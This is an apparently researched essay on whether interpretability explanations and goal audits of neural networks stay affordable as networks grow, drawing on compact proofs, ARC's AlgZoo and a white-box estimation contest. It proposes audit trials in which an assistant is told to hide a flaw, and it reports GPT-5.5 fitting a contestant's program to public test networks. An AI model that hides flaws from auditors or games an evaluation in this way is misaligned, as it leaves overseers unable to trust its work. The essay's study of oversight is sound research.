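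The auditors should also predict what each goal implies in cases they haven't seen, because someone can spot a contradiction without understanding the rest of the goal. Some should work alone and others with an AI assistant. In some trials, the assistant would be told to hide the flaw. Comparing these groups with the assistant working alone would show whether the people contributed anything.

The most important factor is how checking time grows with length. If auditors can check each page separately, a 67-page goal takes 67 hours at one page an hour. If they have to compare every page with every other, the time grows roughly with the square of the length, and the same goal takes about 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

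## Do explanations stay affordable as networks grow?

People can check an explanation only if it is practical to produce. Researchers have measured how much work this takes on small networks, and how fast the work grows with network size matters more than any single measurement. A company could do the work as part of training if it grows in proportion to the network, but nobody could do it for a modern model if it doubles with every layer.

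### The price of a proof

Rao's complexity gap theorem shows that an explanation shorter than the network must be wrong somewhere, but it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by shortening the explanation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off between length and accuracy in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using the experiment that ARC later cited to argue against relying on proofs. They trained 151 networks, each from a different random start, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has about 8,300 parameters, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

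The longest proof, which tries all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks pick the largest number. A network gives each number a share of its attention, and raising a number by one multiplies its share by about 3.4 relative to the others. The network then copies the numbers into its output in proportion to their shares, so it usually outputs the largest. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since accuracy stayed the same when the researchers deleted the part of the attention calculation that depends on order.

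One of the shorter proofs handles the attention and copying steps separately. It checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, and assumes that the model does as badly on every other input as it does on the worst of the related simple inputs. Other proofs use more of the explanation.

| What the proof relies on | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it tries every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
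| Attention and copying as separate steps | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| How those steps work as well | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Attention as one dominant pattern plus a remainder | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the remainder | 2²² | 28.4% |

Lowering the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to require more understanding of the network. Guarantees were also better when that understanding matched the network more faithfully.

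The computation saved should grow with the task. If the networks had to compare eight numbers instead of four, trying every input would take about 34 million times as much computation, while the second proof in the table would take only four times as much. But these figures come from formulas that cover only computation, and the guarantee itself might weaken.

The last row of the table shows the main obstacle. The dominant pattern in the attention calculation is about 600 times as strong as the next, so a person would ignore the rest, but a proof has to allow for the worst case. If 10,000 small errors of size 1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 100, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for a total of 10,000. Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors. They studied networks with a single layer, but in a deep network the worst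 case can grow at every layer until the guarantee is too loose to be useful, even if the real errors stay small. This is a strong reason to doubt that proofs of this kind will work for large models.

### Ten parameters, fully explained

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The networks the center has studied most have to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number at a time, update a few neurons after each, and then score every position. Each neuron is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

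The smallest of these networks has two neurons and ten parameters. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is simply the smaller. Because ReLUs only switch between two straight-line rules, the possible inputs divide into regions, and within each region the output is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs. This network has six regions. In each of them, the difference between its two scores is

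a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and vary from region to region.

In four regions, the larger coefficient always pushes the answer the right way. In the other two, the network is right every time only if the coefficients are equal. They differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network errs on a thin sliver of inputs, which make up about

1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000.

This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured by running the network. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as precisely.

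ARC scored the explanation with surprise accounting. Recording the signs of the ten parameters, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1, takes 14 bits. Recording which coefficient is larger in each of the four easy regions takes another four bits. The near-equality in each of the other two regions adds 11 bits, because a match to one part in 2,048 is an 11-bit coincidence. The total is about 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no higher than the bits of selection that training applied to it, and thinks 40 bits plausibly meets that standard.

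ARC also learned from the explanation how to build a better network by hand, one that never makes a mistake. With every weight set to 1 or −1, one neuron ends up holding x₁ − x₀ and the other x₀ − x₁, with negative values replaced by zero. Given 3 and 1, the neurons hold 0 and 2, and the network correctly picks the second number.

### Why the same method fails at 432 parameters

ARC's next network has four neurons and 32 parameters, takes lists of three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. It already has too many regions for ARC to count checking each one as an adequate explanation, so ARC looked for approximate symmetries that would let one check cover several regions. The resulting estimate of the network's accuracy was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than with the first.

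The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, because each further step can divide the existing regions again. The third network has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers, so a neuron can be on or off at 160 points, which makes 2¹⁶⁰ conceivable combinations. Most of these can't occur, but far fewer would still be too many for the method to handle. At 32 bits each, the network's 432 parameters take up 13,824 bits. If each region took one bit to check and the number of regions quadrupled at every step, the explanation would be longer than the network by the seventh step.

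For the 432-parameter network, ARC therefore looked for neurons with recognisable functions. One neuron approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raised the record. After 3, 1 and 5, for example, they hold about 3 and 2. Three more neurons track the largest number, ignoring one recent position, minus the latest number. Most of the other eleven neurons are densely connected to each other, and ARC's approximations become less accurate as it considers more complicated neurons.

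ARC again designed a better network by hand, with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. But it could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its own design. People can therefore know an excellent method for a task without knowing which method a network uses. For an auditor, a plausible account of how a system could do its job is no evidence that the system does it that way.

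ARC published the network with a challenge to estimate its accuracy from its structure as efficiently as sampling does, and said success would be a major research breakthrough. ARC knew of earlier attempts to fully explain networks that do modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) or the more general operations of mathematical groups, such as combining rotations, but it did not think the field was close to fully understanding AlgZoo. Language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, so ARC argues that fully explaining a language model should practically require explaining these networks first.

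### Calculating an average without running the network

ARC has made more progress on much larger networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron takes a weighted sum of the outputs of all the neurons in the previous layer. Their program receives the weights of one network and estimates its average output over random inputs.

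The method, cumulant propagation, summarises the activity in each layer with statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the neurons' average activities. Second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances, which measure how much each neuron varies and how much pairs of neurons vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution, or bell curve, so they measure how the activity departs from one.

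The program starts with the known statistics of the inputs and updates them layer by layer. The weighted sums are easy to handle. If a layer has averages m and covariances C, multiplying by the weights W gives averages Wm and covariances WCWᵀ. The ReLUs are harder, so the program approximates their effect with a series of polynomials and keeps cumulants only up to some order K. At the end, it reads off the averages.

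For example, if a ReLU neuron's input follows a standard bell curve, we can calculate its average output without running it: exactly 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. Each neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, and sums of many nearly independent quantities come close to a bell curve. Treating a neuron's input as a bell curve therefore becomes more accurate as layers get wider. It becomes less accurate as the network gets deeper, because small departures from the bell curve build up.

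Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and sufficiently high precision, their best method reduces the computation needed, compared with sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they also tested ReLU networks. At a width of 256, the best versions of their method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling in networks with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 times as efficient in networks with four. In networks with eight, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order began to do worse than sampling.

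The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a value exceeded 3, and estimated how often that happened. Using as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, their estimates were typically within 30% even for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which is 100 times too rare for sampling to handle. Sampling does worse than guessing zero for events that rare. ARC needs this kind of advantage to estimate the chance of a catastrophe nobody has seen.

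But random weights are the easier case. Independent weights keep the covariances between different neurons small, and the method relies on this to determine what can be ignored. Training selects weights for their combined effect, which can create strong, specific connections. In a small test, training with the method's estimates in place of samples worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees cover only random networks. Wu and colleagues suggest splitting a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, and expect that finding the structure will require access to the training process. The method also requires a mathematical formula for the distribution of inputs, which nobody has for human conversation.

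### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC wants to solve the random case first and then extend the method to each step of training. To speed this up, it launched a contest in May 2026 with AIcrowd, a platform that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants' programs received the weights of random ReLU networks and a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. They had to estimate the average activity of every neuron in the final layer and could use any method, including sampling. In the main phases, an entry's score was its average squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it used, with any share below a tenth counted as a tenth. Lower scores were better.

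Sampling did better in Phase 1, which used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. For instance, in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) used a fixed set of carefully spaced inputs instead of random ones and scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. A simple analytic method that tracks only averages and covariances did ten times worse than sampling, according to figures in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*.

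*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes both analytic and sampling methods. The team's more elaborate analytic method did worse than plain sampling. Their better entry sampled well-spaced inputs, then corrected the result by calculating the first few layers analytically. This correction reduced the error by 17.6%, so analysing the weights did help when combined with sampling.

For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, expecting this to help methods based on cumulants, and it did. In *Everything we tried*, solo contestant 504aldo reports beating sampling by a factor of about 200. The public scores in the table are in billionths and are comparable only within a column.

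| Method | Phase 1 (256 wide, 32 layers) | Phase 2 (1,024 wide, 16 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 647 | about 1,200 |
| Averages and covariances only | 6,620 | 393 |
| More elaborate analytic method | 1,650 (Team Puffi) | 5.4 (504aldo) |
| Well-spaced inputs | 155 (skye_nygaard) | – |
| Well-spaced inputs with an analytic correction | 91 (Team Puffi) | – |
| Leading public entry | 18 | about 2.7 on 10 September |

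These are leaderboard scores, but AIcrowd decides the prizes by rerunning entries on networks that contestants have not seen. Most contestants also kept their methods private. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), by a contestant who used language models to digest the published write-ups, could not explain the leading Phase 1 entry. A final rescoring had removed two entries with even lower scores that no published technique could account for.

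The scoring rule explains part of sampling's win in Phase 1. It counted a minimum amount of computation even when a method used less, and the simple analytic method used much less. When jamesrahenry gave a similar method and sampling equal computation, they performed about equally well at that size. The depth at which sampling caught up rose with width, from under 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 layers at width 1,024.

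This agrees with a conjecture by Wu and colleagues that their method's error, relative to the natural variation in a network's output, is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the depth and n the width. L/n fell eightfold, from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64 in Phase 2, which should reduce the error limit 512-fold with third-order cumulants (K = 3).

### What the winning calculations had to keep

The contest also shows that a good estimate can ignore very little. In one Phase 1 experiment that jamesrahenry describes, a contestant found that even a method given the exact averages and covariances at every layer would have placed only about fifth. Another contestant deleted the neurons that were active on fewer than about 16 of 1,024 trial inputs. This doubled the error, although it made the network only slightly narrower.

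Checking regions one at a time would have been infeasible, because a tiny change is enough to move almost any input into a different region. In the Phase 1 networks, a random input was typically about 0.0001 from the nearest boundary where some neuron switches on or off, while the inputs had a length of about 16.

504aldo's Phase 2 method had to track the third-order cumulants, which for 1,024 neurons form a table of about a billion numbers. Wu and colleagues' method, which stores the table in a compressed form, would have needed 3.7 times the contest's budget. 504aldo stayed within the budget by compressing the contributions of earlier layers more the further back they were. Keeping only the four most recent contributions made the error about 50 times as large, so the details of early layers still mattered at the end.

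The largest later gain in accuracy came from an empirical shortcut. 504aldo noticed that part of the fourth-order information was close to a multiple of the covariances, with one multiplier per layer. Using this pattern halved the error without extra computation. Nobody knows why the pattern holds. The multipliers came from fitting eight public networks, so this part of the method relies on a regularity in networks of this kind more than it explains any particular network. A similar shortcut in a safety estimate would be worrying, because a dangerous network might not follow the pattern.

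### What this implies for large trained networks

Taken together, the experiments show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to the cost of an explanation.

| Network | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Second-largest of two numbers | 10 | Full explanation in about 40 bits |
| Second-largest of three numbers | 32 | More or less understood |
| Second-largest of ten numbers | 432 | Partly understood in January 2026 |
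| Largest of four numbers | about 8,300 | 95% accuracy proved at a four-millionth of the cost of trying every input |
| Random, four hidden layers | about 330,000 | Average output estimated 10 to 100 times as efficiently as by sampling |
| Random, Phase 2 of the contest | 16.8 million | Average output estimated about 200 times as efficiently as by sampling |

ARC could estimate the average output of a random network with hundreds of thousands of parameters far better than it could estimate the accuracy of a trained network with 432. The rows use different standards of success, so they aren't directly comparable. But depth, and whatever structure training has created, evidently affect the difficulty of estimation more than size does.

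L/n is low for a single pass through a language model, because these models are very wide, but it grows as the model writes. A model with 100 layers, each 10,000 neurons wide, has an L/n of 1/100, which is lower than in Phase 2. The model produces text one piece at a time and feeds each piece back in, so after 1,000 pieces a calculation may have passed through 100,000 layers in sequence, giving an L/n of 10. Language models aren't random MLPs, so these figures only indicate the direction of the effect. They suggest that an agent that reasons at length would be much harder to analyse than a single answer from the same model.

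The main positions on long explanations also differ in how much growth they allow. ARC's ten-parameter explanation takes about four bits per parameter. At the same rate, a network with a trillion parameters would need four trillion bits, or 500 gigabytes. A computer could store that easily, and ARC would welcome that result, but no person could read it in a lifetime. If length grew exponentially, the explanation would be too long even for ARC's purposes. One tiny network can't establish whether growth is linear or exponential, and ARC's trouble with the 432-parameter network shows that its present methods don't achieve linear growth.

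None of these experiments measured how much work it takes to find a goal. The networks compute a fixed function of a few numbers, or nothing in particular, and the researchers were trying to explain their accuracy or average output. Finding a goal could take far less work. The results are therefore mainly evidence against getting a complete explanation soon. They are weaker evidence against the view that a partial explanation is enough, although a partial explanation might miss things like the rarely active neurons.

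### Could AI researchers bring the cost down?

People did most of the early work on explaining networks slowly and by hand, but that is changing. Claude wrote all the code for 504aldo, a one-person team that chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to keep. In about a month of graded submissions, 504aldo improved on ARC's example by a factor of more than 70 and published 25 failed ideas with measurements. Other contestants then built on the code, and one improved it by another 3.5% by changing a single setting.

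ARC encouraged this and says it can now pursue some of its core problems by improving a well-defined score, which suits language models. The rapid shortening of the Riemann hypothesis proof also suggests that the first explanation an AI finds may be far longer than necessary.

But AI researchers also pursue the score in unwanted ways. According to jamesrahenry, one contestant discovered that GPT-5.5 had fitted its program to the public test networks only because another language model audited the work. A different contestant disclosed a flaw in how operations were counted that roughly doubled the available computation. Another ran about ninety experiments on a learned mechanism that contributed nothing.

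In the contest, people could catch such problems by comparing estimates with a billion or more sample runs. They couldn't do that for a catastrophe too rare to turn up in any sample. They would have to trust the explanation because the method that produced it had proved reliable in cases that sampling could check. If the AI that developed the method might be misaligned, that trust would need further support.

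Faster research also can't make a method practical for large networks if the computation it needs grows exponentially. If the computation doubles with each layer, doing it a thousand times faster allows only about ten more layers. AI researchers would have to find a different kind of method, as ARC did when it switched from regions to cumulants. Progress in AI may also make networks larger and deeper before anyone has explained the present ones.

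### Results that would change the forecast

The most informative next result would be an automatic method that meets ARC's challenge on the 432-parameter network. ARC suggests testing such a method on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights, or preferably on networks trained from other random starts, so that a lucky guess doesn't count. If the same method then worked on trained networks with 4,000 and 40,000 parameters, and the compute it needed stayed within a fixed multiple of the compute used for training, pessimists should expect much larger explanations to be feasible too. The evidence would be even better if the method found a planted failure that occurs once in a billion inputs.

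Optimists should lower their expectations if well-funded teams, with AI doing most of the work, kept finding that the effort needed to explain a trained network multiplied with each added layer. Failure on random networks would be more damaging to ARC's approach, because its conjecture covers every network. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any method that analyses the weights can match sampling on random networks as the depth grows without limit. A proof that no such method can would refute the conjecture in its present form.

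To study goal auditing, researchers could train agents of increasing size to reach targets that only the researchers know, and measure how much computation an auditor needs to identify each target from the agent's internals. They should also measure how much computation it takes to explain the agent's whole performance. If the first amount stayed nearly flat as the agents grew while the second rose steeply, people could give up on complete explanations of large networks and still hope to identify their goals.
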